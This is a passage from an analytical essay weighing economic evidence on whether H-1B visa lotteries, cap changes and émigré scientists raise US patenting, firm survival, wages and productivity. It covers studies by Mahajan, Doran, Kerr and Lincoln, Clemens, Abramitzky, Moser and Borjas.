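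Most of the rest probably comes from losing firms that found another foreign graduate. Winning firms employed more recently hired young graduates from India but fewer from Canada and Mexico, whose citizens can get a separate visa under the North American trade agreement, so some losing firms evidently hired Canadians and Mexicans instead. Losing firms also seem to have applied for more H-1B workers over the next two years. About 12 per cent of the applications in the 2007 lottery were for people already in the country on student visas, whom a losing firm could sometimes keep for a while.

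Winning firms may also have let go of immigrants they already employed, or not replaced those who left. The payroll data can't distinguish this from hiring by firms that lost the lottery. The data also omit new workers outside the 25 states they cover, which makes the 0.29 estimate slightly too low.

This affects any claim about output per worker. The start-up study's estimate for firms that applied for one person is equivalent to about 13 extra first patents per 100 wins, or one for every eight. But at firms with up to ten staff, 100 wins added about 64 graduates, counting both immigrants and natives. If the start-ups added graduates at that rate, they got about one extra first patent for every five extra graduates. At the rate for all firms, 39 graduates per 100 wins, it would be about one for every three.

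These conversions assume that the firm's first choice was no better than the person it hired after losing the lottery. If the first choice was better, some of the gain came from hiring better people rather than more people, so the conversions overstate what one more person adds.

### Can the two crowd-out estimates both be right?

Doran and colleagues found that a win in the cap-day lotteries reduced the number of other jobs by about 1.5 at firms with ten or fewer staff, leaving the winner half a worker smaller. Mahajan and colleagues found that a win left such firms one worker larger. The intervals for the change in headcount are -1.15 to 0.11 in the first study and 0.35 to 1.66 in the second. They don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

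Mahajan and colleagues argue that the cap-day studies measure the value of an additional foreign graduate to firms that mostly had some already, while the 2007 study includes firms that might otherwise have got none. A firm in a cap-day lottery could have applied earlier in the season and received visas without a draw. The researchers rebuilt the cap-day sample from government files and found that 63 per cent of the firms in the regular draw of August 2005 already had at least one new visa approved that season, as did 59 per cent in the regular draw of May 2006. In April 2007 no firm had one, because every regular application went into the lottery.

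The argument is plausible, but the share of firms with earlier visas is hard to reconcile with Doran and colleagues' own count, in which about three quarters of applicants had filed all their petitions of a given type on a single day. The two counts cover somewhat different firms, which may explain part of the difference.

The 2007 lottery is a better test, because Doran and colleagues studied it too. At the smallest firms, they found a loss of 0.8 other workers per visa, so a winner ended up 0.2 of a worker larger. With their method, moving from the cap-day draws to the full lottery raises the estimated change in headcount from -0.5 to 0.2. This increase covers about half the distance to Mahajan and colleagues' figure of 1.0, and it fits the argument about earlier visas.

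The other half of the difference is between two estimates of the same lottery, so it must come from the methods. The later study looks stronger here because Mahajan and colleagues cleaned the application counts and compared each firm with its own past. But the 2007 lottery lacks the complete list of losers that the cap-day lotteries have, and cleaning the counts can't fully make up for that.

The two studies agree more closely on which workers lost out. Doran and colleagues estimated each worker's likely birthplace and found that winning firms employed almost one fewer other immigrant per visa, with no sign that they employed fewer natives. Many winners would therefore probably have hired another foreign graduate if they had lost the lottery, which would help explain why winners patented no more than losers.

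### Survival and sales

Firms that won all their applications in 2007 were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be operating in a later year than firms that lost them all (interval 1.3 to 3.7). Mahajan and colleagues also report that sales and payroll both rose by more than 20 per cent, with estimates of 0.27 for sales (interval 0.13 to 0.40) and 0.22 for payroll (interval 0.10 to 0.33).

But these are changes in the inverse hyperbolic sine, and they have the same trouble with zeros as the patent counts. A firm that closes stays in the data with sales of zero. If it had sales of $1 million, its transformed sales fall from 14.5 to zero when the data are in dollars, or from 7.6 to zero when they are in thousands of dollars. Saving 2.5 such firms in every 100 would add 0.36 to the average with data in dollars and 0.19 with data in thousands. The sales estimate is 0.27, so most of it may be the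 survival gain measured in another way.

Among firms that stayed open, sales per worker rose by 1.9 per cent and average pay by 1.2 per cent, but both confidence intervals include zero. Winners lasted longer and employed more people, but it isn't clear that they became more productive.

Some of the extra jobs also exist because winning firms are more likely to survive. If a six-person firm would have closed without its visa worker, winning the lottery saved all six jobs. A 2.5-percentage-point increase in survival therefore adds an average of about 0.15 jobs per winning firm of that size.

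The 2020 lotteries are a useful check because USCIS kept the entries that lost. Across about 33,000 firms, winning every entry raised the chance of survival by 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.6. Transformed sales rose by 0.19 and payroll by 0.21, close to the 2007 figures. Sales per worker fell by 1.8 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. Winners again employed more immigrant graduates and no fewer native ones. The rise was smaller than in 2007, perhaps because firms had come to expect lotteries and planned for losing.

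The 2020 data don't identify the people with US graduate degrees, who had better odds, so a firm's win rate partly reflects whom it wanted to hire. The 2007 data have a quite different flaw, the missing losers. Economic conditions were also nearly opposite, since the 2007 winners started work on the eve of a recession and the 2020 winners during a recovery. Errors in the two sets of data would therefore be unlikely to produce similar answers.

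Winning visas may improve survival mainly at young firms. *How Immigration Rules Shape Firm Dynamics in the US Technology Sector*, by Mandelman, Mehra and Shen, compares firms' win rates in the lotteries for fiscal 2014 and 2015 with their survival over the next five years. It covers more than 15,200 firms active between 2011 and 2020. Among high-technology firms less than five years old, those that got every visa they wanted were about 3 percentage points more likely to stay in business than those that got none. The effect was strongest at young firms with more than ten employees, and there was none at firms older than five years.

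The working paper *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* (2024) gives a likely reason. Small technology firms often need very specialised skills and can't always find a suitable substitute in the United States. Large companies can place a worker in a foreign office and enter the lottery again the following year.

This study also counted attempts from the Labor Department's free applications, so some of the firms it counted as losers may never have petitioned. This is a bigger problem for survival than for most outcomes, because a firm that is about to close is especially likely not to follow through with a petition. A fairly small number of such firms could produce a 3-point effect.

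Mandelman and colleagues also built a model of the whole economy, in which firms enter, hire and close. When they removed the visa fees, legal costs and lottery, 65 per cent more firms entered, high-technology output rose by 26 per cent, and the average productivity of surviving firms rose by nearly half a per cent. Keeping the existing cap but giving young firms priority in the lottery raised entry by 20 per cent and average productivity by nearly 1.5 per cent. But the model assumes that skilled foreign workers are more productive than skilled natives, so its results can't be evidence that they are.

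### New products

Many firms develop things they never patent. Khanna and Lee, in *High-Skill Immigration, Innovation, and Creative Destruction*, studied the products that companies launched and withdrew. They matched Labor Department visa applications to retail scanner data, which record what shops sell, and to the accounts of listed companies. A 10 per cent increase in the share of H-1B workers was associated with a 2 per cent increase in the rate of product reallocation, which counts both new and discontinued products. For example, if a firm raised its H-1B share from 10 to 11 per cent, one would expect its reallocation rate to rise from 20 to about 20.4 per cent. A higher H-1B share was also associated with faster revenue growth.

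Because Khanna and Lee's study does not use a lottery, the same correlation could appear even if the visa holders added nothing. For example, a company about to launch a new range may hire more engineers to prepare for it. The applications also overstate hiring, and product turnover is only a loose measure of innovation, because a new flavour of crisps may count as much as a new kind of battery. The result fits the idea that skilled immigrants help firms develop products, but it adds little evidence that they do.

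### The pay of colleagues

Economists call it a spillover when a worker raises the output of other people or other firms. Pay is one rough sign of spillovers. Mahajan and colleagues tracked the earnings of everyone who worked in 2006 at a lottery firm with up to 100 staff, and followed them to 2011 even if they changed employer. The table compares people whose 2006 employer won all its applications with similar people whose employer lost them all.

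| Staff in 2006 | Change in pay | 95% interval | Share of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant graduates up to 40, recently hired | +5.0% | 0.1 to 9.9 | 7% |
| Native graduates up to 40, recently hired | +4.1% | -0.6 to 8.8 | 5% |
| Immigrant graduates up to 40, longer-serving | -1.5% | -6.0 to 3.0 | 3% |
| Native graduates up to 40, longer-serving | -5.4% | -10.1 to -0.7 | 4% |
| Graduates over 40 | +1.3% | -1.1 to 3.7 | 24% |
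| Non-graduates | +3.1% | 0.6 to 5.6 | 56% |

"Recently hired" means less than three years at the firm. Young native graduates who had been there longer were the only group that clearly lost out. They were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to still work for the same employer. Mahajan and colleagues infer that these are the workers a new visa worker can most easily replace. Their recently hired colleagues may have learned from the newcomer or moved up into the jobs that longer-serving staff left.

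The researchers tested six groups, and none of the results would be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. They also explained the results after seeing them, and could just as easily have explained the opposite pattern, with gains for longer-serving graduates who supervise the newcomers.

The size of the gains is a little suspicious too. Weighted by the number of records, the changes in pay average about 2.3 per cent. At a firm of 20 people, that adds up to nearly half of one person's salary, which is a lot for a single hire to add to other people's pay. Some of the difference may arise because more of the losing firms closed, and people often take a pay cut after their employer closes. Avoiding that pay cut would benefit the staff, but it wouldn't mean the visa worker had made them better at their jobs.

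Estimates differ on whether visa workers themselves are paid less than domestic workers. Hegarty and Mehra (2026) find that people likely to hold the visa earn 2.8 per cent more on average than domestic workers in the skilled occupations that rely on it, while other estimates show visa holders earning much less than comparable natives. Among firms in the 2007 lottery, winning did not lower average pay.

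### How easily can a native graduate replace an immigrant one?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite for inputs that do exactly the same job, and when it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. Mahajan and colleagues estimate that it is 4.3 between immigrant and native graduates, so if immigrants became 1 per cent more expensive relative to natives, a firm would employ about 4.3 per cent fewer immigrants for each native.

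The lottery didn't change anyone's price, so they worked backwards from employment using a model. In the model, an extra immigrant graduate affects native graduates in two ways. The firm needs fewer natives for a given amount of output, but it can also produce more and sell it at a lower price, and that growth calls for more natives. In the simplest version, where all workers are graduates, a 1 per cent rise in immigrants changes the number of natives by this percentage:

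*s*ᵢ(ε − σ) / [(1 − *s*ₙ)ε + *s*ₙσ − 1]

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. The shares *s*ᵢ and *s*ₙ are the fractions of revenue paid to immigrant and native graduates. If σ is larger than ε, natives lose more jobs to replacement than they gain from growth.

The researchers used a longer version that includes non-graduates. They took 2.92 for ε from earlier research on traded goods and calculated the shares from their own data, which left σ as the only unknown. They measured the employment changes among young, recently hired graduates. In this group, winning everything raised the number of immigrants by about 6.4 per cent and lowered the number of natives by about 1.5 per cent. A σ of about 4.3 fits those two numbers.

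The estimated fall of 1.5 per cent is imprecise, with an interval that runs from a fall of 4.8 per cent to a rise of 1.8 per cent. If the true change were zero, the same formula would give a σ of about 2.2. A rise of 1.8 per cent would give a value just above 1, while no finite value fits a fall of 4.8 per cent, as if the two groups were interchangeable. So we can't learn much about σ from the lottery data alone, although Mahajan and colleagues point out that other studies with similar models have found values close to theirs. They expect σ to be higher for a single occupation such as computer science.

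In *The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers*, Clemens and Lewis studied a lottery for temporary visas in non-farm jobs that don't need a degree. According to the American Economic Association, they surveyed 472 businesses that had entered in 2021 or 2022. They found that the elasticity of substitution between foreign and native workers was only 0.8 to 2.2. Firms that could employ more foreign workers produced more, with an elasticity of 0.20 to 0.22, and employed at least as many natives as before. On these estimates, a degree doesn't make a worker harder to replace, and a firm that loses a graduate in the lottery may have more alternatives than one that loses a landscaper.

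### The same programmer in two countries

*The Effect of International Migration on Productivity* (Clemens 2012) follows workers rather than firms, using the personnel records of a large Indian software company that sends staff to clients abroad. The company entered 14,799 people in the 2007 and 2008 lotteries. Winners and losers belonged to the same project teams and used the same technology, but winners could work at the client's office in the United States, while losers worked on the project from India.

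By June 2009, 45 per cent of the 2007 winners were in the United States, compared with 14 per cent of the losers. Many of the other winners had already come home, since a typical project abroad lasts 6 to 15 months, and some losers had gone to clients in other countries. Winning therefore raised the share of people working outside India by about 22 percentage points, and it raised average pay by $12,641 a year. Dividing the pay gain by the increase in the share working abroad implies that working abroad raised pay by about $58,000 a year.

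That is about six times what the same people earned in India, or between 2 and 2.5 times after adjusting for prices. Ordinary comparisons of programmers in the two countries show a gap of about $71,000, so more than three quarters of that gap remains when the workers are alike. The published version, *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (Clemens 2013), concludes that skill, technology and the ease of trading the product together explain much less than half of the gap.

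The higher pay here probably reflects higher output. Clients paid the company about $75,000 a year more for a worker on site than for one in India. They could have had the software written in India, so they must have thought the worker's presence was worth the extra money.

The workers didn't keep the gain when they went home. Two years after the lottery, winners who were back in India earned only 3.2 per cent more than losers there. Clemens calculates that experience abroad can have raised their pay in India by at most 6.3 per cent. If they had become much better programmers in the United States, Indian employers would presumably have paid them much more. The extra value seems to have come from their surroundings in the United States, such as direct contact with the client.

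By 2009, 24.9 per cent of the 2007 lottery's losers and 15.8 per cent of its winners had left the company. Clemens assigned those who had left to each possible location in turn, and the estimates didn't change significantly.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that staff at the client's office did more of the high-level design, while staff in India wrote more of the code. The $58,000 is therefore the value of changing both a programmer's country and their tasks, at one company whose business was sending people to its clients.

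## Does an extra skilled worker add research, or move it from elsewhere?

A lottery can show what a visa did for the firm that won it, but not what it did for the country, because one firm's win can also affect other firms, including those that lost.

### Two firms and one visa

Suppose two firms each have ten engineers and get five patents a year. Both apply for a visa for one foreign engineer. Firm A wins the draw, and its new engineer adds 0.3 patents a year there. The effect measured by comparing the two firms then depends on what happens at firm B.

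| What happens at firm B | A's patents | B's patents | Lottery estimate (A minus B) | Gain for the two firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It copies A's invention and improves on it | 5.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| It loses customers to A and cuts its research | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It hires a graduate whom A would otherwise have taken | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

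In the last row, A would have hired a local graduate if it had lost the lottery. It hires the visa worker instead, B hires the graduate, and both firms end up with 11 engineers. Comparing the two firms shows no effect, although together they have one more engineer than they would have had. So the heavy crowd-out that Doran and colleagues found inside winning firms is compatible with no crowd-out in the country as a whole, if the displaced graduates find engineering jobs elsewhere. It is also compatible with the country gaining no engineers, if those graduates leave engineering.

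Real lotteries have thousands of entrants, and most of these side effects fall on firms that never applied or equally on winners and losers. Comparing winners with losers therefore correctly estimates the effect on the winner but leaves out the effects on everyone else.

### Using changes in the cap

A change in the national cap affects every employer at once, so economists can compare whole cities, states or industries and capture some of the effects that firms have on one another. Congress raised the cap from 65,000 to 115,000 for fiscal 1999 and 2000 and to 195,000 for the next three years, then let it fall back to 65,000.

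Employers in San Francisco had asked for a great many visas per resident, and employers in Pascagoula, Mississippi, for hardly any. If visas raise patenting, San Francisco should gain more when the cap goes up and lose more when it comes down. The usual equation is

*Y* = place effect + year effect + β × (reliance × ln *H*) + error

where *Y* is a place's patents in a given year (usually in logarithms), reliance is its past use of visa workers, and *H* is the number of visa holders in the whole country. The place effect removes permanent differences, such as the size of a city. The year effect removes anything that happened to all places together, such as a recession. What remains, β, measures how much more a reliant place responds to the national change. Economists call this a shift-share design, because it combines a national shift with each place's share.

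The method is attractive because no single city sets the cap, but cities don't come to rely on visa workers at random. Suppose visas have no effect on patents, which grow by 6 per cent a year in a reliant city and 2 per cent in another, both before and after the cap rises. The place effect removes only the gap in the *level* of patenting. After five years, patents are up 34 per cent in the first city and 10 per cent in the second, and a researcher using the method would wrongly attribute the difference to visas.

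The technology boom around 2000 made computing centres grow quickly and also led their employers to press for more visas, so growth and visas could have risen together even if the visas had no effect. Projecting each place's earlier growth forward doesn't fully solve this problem, because the boom ended partway through the period. The choice of adjustment can also change the result for patents, as it did for Doran and colleagues.

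### Patents in cities and states

The best-known study of this kind, Kerr and Lincoln's *The Supply Side of Innovation* (2010), covers 281 US cities from 1995 to 2007. The researchers inferred each inventor's probable ethnicity from their name. They measured each city's reliance on visas by Labor Department applications per resident in 2001 and 2002, and separately by immigrant scientists and engineers without US citizenship per resident in the 1990 census.

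When the number of visa holders in the country grew by 10 per cent, patenting by Indian and Chinese inventors grew by an extra 1 to 4 per cent for each standard deviation of reliance on the visas. Total patenting grew by an extra 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. There was little effect on patenting by inventors with Anglo-Saxon names, who produced about 70 per cent of domestic patents. This suggests the newcomers added patents without displacing other inventors' work or making those inventors much more productive.

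In the study's state-level survey data, the same 10 per cent growth went with about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent more scientists and engineers in total. Research staff and patents therefore rose by similar percentages, as they would if the newcomers patented about as much as the people already there. That implies an elasticity of patents to research staff near one. This is only a rough check, because the employment figures are for states and the patent figures are for cities, and one of the two employment estimates is not clearly different from zero.

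Kerr and Lincoln also ran the test on 22 Canadian cities, using the US visa numbers, and found no effect. A trend common to North America, such as the growing number of engineers trained in India and China, therefore can't explain the result, though a purely American trend still could. The evidence on timing is weaker. If visas cause patents, the patents should follow the visas, but when they let the effect arrive earlier or later, the pattern changed with the details of the equation. A city's reliance on the visas, when measured in 2001 and 2002, may also partly reflect the boom. The 1990 measure is safer, and it gives smaller effects.

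Peri, Shih and Sparber (2015), in *STEM Workers, H-1B Visas, and Productivity in US Cities*, went back further, to 1980. They measured each city's reliance on foreign workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) by where those workers lived that year, and combined that with national visa flows. The boom can't have affected the 1980 count, but the cities that attracted foreign engineers then may have had the kind of industry that boomed later.

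City comparisons also mismeasure the national effect when people or firms move. Using census data since 1960, Amior (2020), in *Immigration, Local Crowd-Out and Undercoverage Bias*, could not reject the hypothesis that new immigrants displace existing residents from US states and commuting areas one for one. The study covers all immigrants, and skilled ones may differ. If an engineer leaves San Francisco for Denver because of a newcomer, Denver's patents go up, San Francisco looks worse by comparison, and the method understates the national gain. If a company instead moves its laboratory to San Francisco to be near the new talent, the method counts the whole laboratory as a gain, though the country has gained much less.

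The estimated effects are larger over longer periods. *How Much Does Immigration Boost Innovation?* (Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle, 2010) followed US states from 1940 to 2000 and estimated that a rise of one percentage point in immigrant graduates' share of a state's population increased patents per head by 9 to 18 per cent.

That is more than the immigrants' own inventions would account for. In the working-paper version, Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle (2008) first calculated what the newcomers would add if they had no effect on anyone else. If immigrant graduates are a fraction *a* of the population and produce a fraction *b* of patents, one more percentage point raises patents per head by

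0.01 × (*b* − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *a*)]

In a 2003 survey of graduates, immigrants produced 24 per cent of patents. Immigrant graduates made up 3.5 per cent of the population in 2000, so the formula gives a gain of about 6 per cent. Anything above that should come from spillovers, which would account for between a third and two thirds of the total gain on the published range. Immigrants in the survey patented at twice the rate of natives, but only because more of them had degrees in science and engineering.

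The state estimates use where people of the same origin lived in 1940 to predict where immigrants would settle. Wright (2022), in *Replication of “How Much Does Immigration Boost Innovation?”*, reproduced the published tables exactly and then examined which immigrants most affected the results. Five combinations of origin and decade account for about half the weight in the estimate for graduates, and four of the five are from the 1990s. The reliability of the results therefore depends largely on whether innovation would have grown faster anyway in states that received many Asian immigrants in that decade.

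Wright concluded that the findings hold up well, and the published version (2026) reaches the same conclusion. But the individual estimates behind the average vary widely. Taken alone, immigration from Asian countries other than China and India implies a very large rise in patenting in the decade to 2000 and a fall in the decade before. The average may still be right, but 9 to 18 per cent is probably too narrow a range. A state can also gain inventors at the expense of other states, and a comparison between states would count that as new invention.

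### Industries that got the extra visas

*Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2026) compares industries instead of places. The industries that sponsor the most visas hardly change from year to year, although the leading firms change a lot. Computer systems design received between 22 and 53 per cent of all H-1B visas throughout the period, always far more than any other industry. Raising the cap therefore, in effect, increases the supply of workers to a few known industries.

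Over the five years of higher caps, Congress authorised 490,000 visas above the old limit. The researchers multiplied that number by each industry's share of visas in 1998 to 2000 and divided by its workforce in 2000. They call the result exposure, meaning the number of extra visas per 100 existing workers. It was about 0.08 in the median industry and nearly 13 in computer services. Exposure overstates how many people came, because employers didn't fill the 195,000 places available in each of the last three years.

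Exposed industries had already been pulling ahead in the 1990s, so Abramitzky and colleagues built a synthetic control for each industry. This was a weighted mixture of other industries with a similar share of graduates, whose combined incomes had followed the same path as the industry's up to 2000. They then subtracted the mixture's later incomes and exposure from the industry's. In one version, catalogue and mail-order houses, a category that includes Amazon, make up 43 per cent of the mixture for graduates' pay in computer services.

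A test of the method used payroll data from the 1990s, before the extra visas could have had much effect, so any effect it found would be an error. The method removed 12 per cent of the error in the simpler comparison when it had two years of history, and 53 to 57 per cent when it had six or more. The main income results use census data, which offer only three earlier dates (1980, 1990 and 2000) and so don't allow the same test. Those results probably still include some of the old trend.

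The table shows the percentage change in income in 2010 to 2019 for each point of exposure, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Workers | Non-STEM jobs | STEM jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Native graduates | +1.2 (0.5 to 1.8) | -0.1 (-0.3 to 0.0) |
| Native non-graduates | +0.8 (-1.4 to 2.9) | +0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) |
| Immigrant graduates who arrived before 1998 | +1.5 (0.4 to 2.6) | 0.0 (-0.5 to 0.5) |
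| Immigrant non-graduates who arrived before 1998 | +1.9 (1.3 to 2.6) | +1.0 (0.4 to 1.5) |

In computer services, where exposure was nearly 13, the first figure means that native graduates outside STEM jobs earned about 15 per cent more. The estimate for native non-graduates outside STEM, who are 61 per cent of the workforce, is much less certain.

Abramitzky and colleagues rely heavily on the difference between the two columns, because a technology boom that raised both incomes and the demand for visas should have raised engineers' pay most. Instead the gains went mainly to their co-workers, such as managers and sales staff, whose work becomes more valuable when there are more engineers. For each point of exposure, native employment in STEM jobs fell by 0.9 per cent, with an interval from a fall of 2.5 per cent to a rise of 0.7, while immigrant employment in those jobs rose by about 4 per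 cent. So there isn't much sign that the newcomers displaced native engineers. The paper also cites Mayda and others, who found that firms did not hire more natives to make up for the 2004 cut in the visa cap.

The main weakness is that most of the useful variation in exposure comes from one industry, computer services. The researchers also ran a version in which it was the only exposed industry, then repeated the calculation for every other industry as though that one had received the visas. For native graduates outside STEM jobs, a gap as large as the one in computer services turned up by chance 13 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the method. Non-graduates had larger gains in the same version, and gains of that size turned up by chance 2 to 8 per cent of the time among all industries, but 12 to 33 per cent among those with similar shares of graduates. Many other things affected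 the computer industry after 2000, and their effects can't be separated from those of the visas by studying a single industry.

### Gains for the customers

If visa workers made the computer industry more productive, its customers should have benefited from cheaper or better software, but its suppliers need not have. In the standard model, a more productive firm lowers its price and sells just enough more to keep its revenue, and its spending on supplies, the same. If the visas had only made labour cheaper, firms would also have changed their mix of staff and purchased inputs, which would have affected suppliers.

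Incomes rose more in industries that bought more from exposed suppliers. For example, insurance companies buy far more computer services than child day care providers do. Insurance workers' incomes rose 1.0 per cent more than day care workers' in 2001 to 2009, and 1.6 per cent more in 2010 to 2019. The effect on the exposed industries' own suppliers was indistinguishable from zero. Abramitzky and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of higher productivity, but call it suggestive, because the reasoning fails if customers respond to lower prices by spending more. Opposite effects on suppliers could also cancel out.

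Comparing cities misses most of these gains. An insurer in Ohio buys much the same software as one in California, so both states benefit about equally and the gain drops out of the comparison. From the pattern of purchases, Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that regional comparisons miss roughly 40 per cent of the total effect, with a range of 35 to 55 per cent depending on the regions and weights they use. The estimate assumes that exposure through a supplier has the same effect, point for point, as employing the visa workers directly. Their own comparison has a milder form of the same problem, since it misses any gain that reaches every industry equally.

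### Why the patents rose somewhere else

For research, the patent results matter more than the pay results, and here Abramitzky and colleagues found no gain. They used the patents of listed companies in 79 industries. With a synthetic control, they estimate that one standard deviation more exposure lowered patenting after 2000 by 12 per cent, with an interval from a fall of 23 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent. A simple comparison without it suggests a rise of about 70 per cent, but that whole apparent gain came from industries that were already patenting faster in the 1990s.

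The zero estimate is less precise than it looks, though. Most employees don't do research, so the researchers also measured exposure relative to each industry's scientists and engineers. On this measure, one standard deviation is about eight extra visa workers per 100 research staff, and the estimated change in patenting is -9 per cent, with an interval from -25 to 11. If patents rose in proportion to research staff, eight more people per 100 would bring 8 per cent more patents, which is within the interval. The true increase in research staff was also smaller than eight, because employers left part of the higher cap unused and many visa holders did other work. This version is therefore consistent with an extra researcher adding nothing or adding as much as the average one. The main version's narrower interval seems to depend on the source of the employment figures. Replacing payroll counts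 with census counts alone raises its upper end from 1 to 15 per cent.

The regional rise that Kerr and Lincoln found appears in the same patent data. States with above-median use of visas patented at the same pace as other states before 1999, and by 2019 they were about 75 per cent ahead. But the lead was only 34 per cent in computer systems design, compared with 110 per cent in industries that employed almost no visa workers.

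Kerr and Lincoln removed computer and communications patents to check that one booming sector wasn't responsible for their results, which survived but were somewhat smaller. This check is less reassuring than it seemed at the time because the visas went mainly to computer services. An effect that persists without computing might come from something else that was happening in the same places.

The extra patents might also come from a local spillover, with engineers in one industry helping inventors in another nearby. Abramitzky and colleagues found no significant link between the extra patents and industries that bought from the exposed ones, though purchase records don't capture ideas that travel through conversations and job changes. Still, a spillover several times larger than the direct effect needs better evidence. The simpler explanation is that the places that hired visa workers were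 going to do well anyway.

The computer industry may have kept improving, since many software improvements are never patented. The patent records also exclude private companies, which include nearly all start-ups, the only group in which a lottery study found more patents.

### When the work moves abroad

Everything so far concerns the United States. A visa's effect on the pace of research worldwide depends on what the worker would have done without it, and most skilled applicants would have worked somewhere.

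Suppose an engineer would produce 0.2 patents a year in Bangalore and 0.3 in Boston. If the engineer gets a visa, the United States gains 0.3 patents a year and India loses 0.2, so the world gains 0.1. If the visa is refused and the American company employs the engineer in Vancouver instead, where the output is 0.25, the United States still misses out on 0.3 patents a year, but the world misses out on only 0.05.

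Glennon (2024) found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* that companies moved skilled jobs abroad when H-1B visas ran short. This makes some of the earlier results harder to interpret, because the studies count foreign work differently. Doran and colleagues matched patents to companies by name. If a company loses the lottery but keeps its chosen engineer in a foreign office and owns the resulting patents, it looks as inventive as a winner, and the lottery appears to have no effect even if the engineer is very productive. This matters little for a firm of six people, but it could matter a lot for a multinational. Kerr and Lincoln counted only inventors living in the United States, so an engineer who moves from Vancouver to Seattle and keeps inventing at the same rate is a pure gain in their data.

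Neither approach measures the change in the world total. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same people in both places, as Clemens did with the Indian programmers. That evidence suggests that moving people can raise world output without adding anyone to the world's workforce, but the evidence covers pay and client fees, not inventions.

In 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). Of those living outside the United States, 58 per cent put their chance of moving there within three years above one in four. Of those already in the country, 69 per cent said that visa problems for foreign researchers and students seriously hampered AI research there. Only 17 per cent of the people contacted finished the survey, and those who cared about migration may have been more likely to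 answer. Since all the respondents had already published at top conferences, most would presumably have carried on with research wherever they lived. A visa for one of them would mainly change where the work was done, along with any gain from better colleagues and equipment. That gain may not be small, because 91 per cent named professional opportunities as an important reason for choosing a country.

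## What happens when outstanding scientists arrive or leave?

Most lottery winners were programmers and analysts, and few led a scientific field. The evidence on leading scientists comes from rarer events: the Nazi dismissals of scientists, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the US immigration quotas of the 1920s and the sudden deaths of eminent researchers. Economists have compared the fields and colleagues that each event affected heavily with those it barely affected.

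### Chemists who fled the Nazis

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff. It extended the order to Austria in 1938. By 1941 universities in the two countries had lost 93 of their 535 academic chemists, and 26 of them went on to work in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, measured how patenting by US inventors changed in the émigrés' fields, excluding the émigrés' own patents.

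The researchers used the patent office's technology classes as fields. They compared the 60 classes in which émigrés held patents between 1920 and 1970 with 106 classes in which other German chemists held US patents but no émigré did. Patents by US inventors rose from 149 a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the average émigré class, and from 218 to 249 in the average comparison class. After adjusting for the age of each technology and a few other differences, the researchers estimate that émigré classes gained an extra 75 patents each per year, or 31 per cent of the average in the comparison classes.

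The list of émigré classes depends partly on what the chemists patented after they moved. If an émigré took a job in a booming field, that field would count as one that émigrés had helped. So the researchers also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, which nobody could have chosen with an American career in mind. US patenting in those fields rose by 24 per cent relative to the others. Only some of those fields received an émigré, so the implied effect of receiving one is larger, 71 per cent. Moser and colleagues think the first estimate was too low because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish.

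The 26 professors probably did not produce the whole increase themselves. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 for each professor. Some of that is double counting, because one patent can belong to several classes. But the professors were also part of a much larger movement of refugees. The researchers traced another 34 younger German chemists who moved to the United States before becoming professors, and found that they patented in the same fields. The 31 per cent increase is better understood as the effect of all the refugees.

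The gain came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields. US inventors who had already patented there before 1933 did no better than others, and perhaps slightly worse. Each émigré class gained 58 more new inventors a year than it otherwise would have, and about 44 of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes.

Moser and colleagues take this as a sign that invention grew overall. I discount this evidence somewhat, because a young chemist who chose an émigré field over another would count twice, as a gain in the first and a loss in the second. Consistent with this, the average number of first-time inventors rose from 92 to 112 a year in the émigré classes and fell from 144 to 109 in the others.

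The effect was also slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than 20 years after the dismissals. When the researchers allowed each class to continue its own earlier trend, the estimates stayed about the same size, but many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant.

### Mathematicians from the Soviet Union

For most of the twentieth century the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and the two communities came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for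 Americans and 8.1 for the Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind.

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compared American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as Soviet mathematicians with those who didn't, before and after 1992. Their main measure of overlap is the correlation between the mix of fields an American had published in and the mix in Soviet mathematics as a whole. An American with a correlation of one lost 0.13 papers a year after 1992, relative to an American with a correlation of zero. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, or about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published in that time.

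Hardly anyone lost a third, though, because nobody's work matched the Soviet mix perfectly. The highest correlation with that mix among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63. The average for American doctoral advisers was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3 per cent by the same estimate.

The loss among the Americans who overlapped most was still substantial. Borjas and Doran used each person's career up to 1991 to predict how much they would publish between 1992 and 1999, and compared that with what they did publish:

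| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
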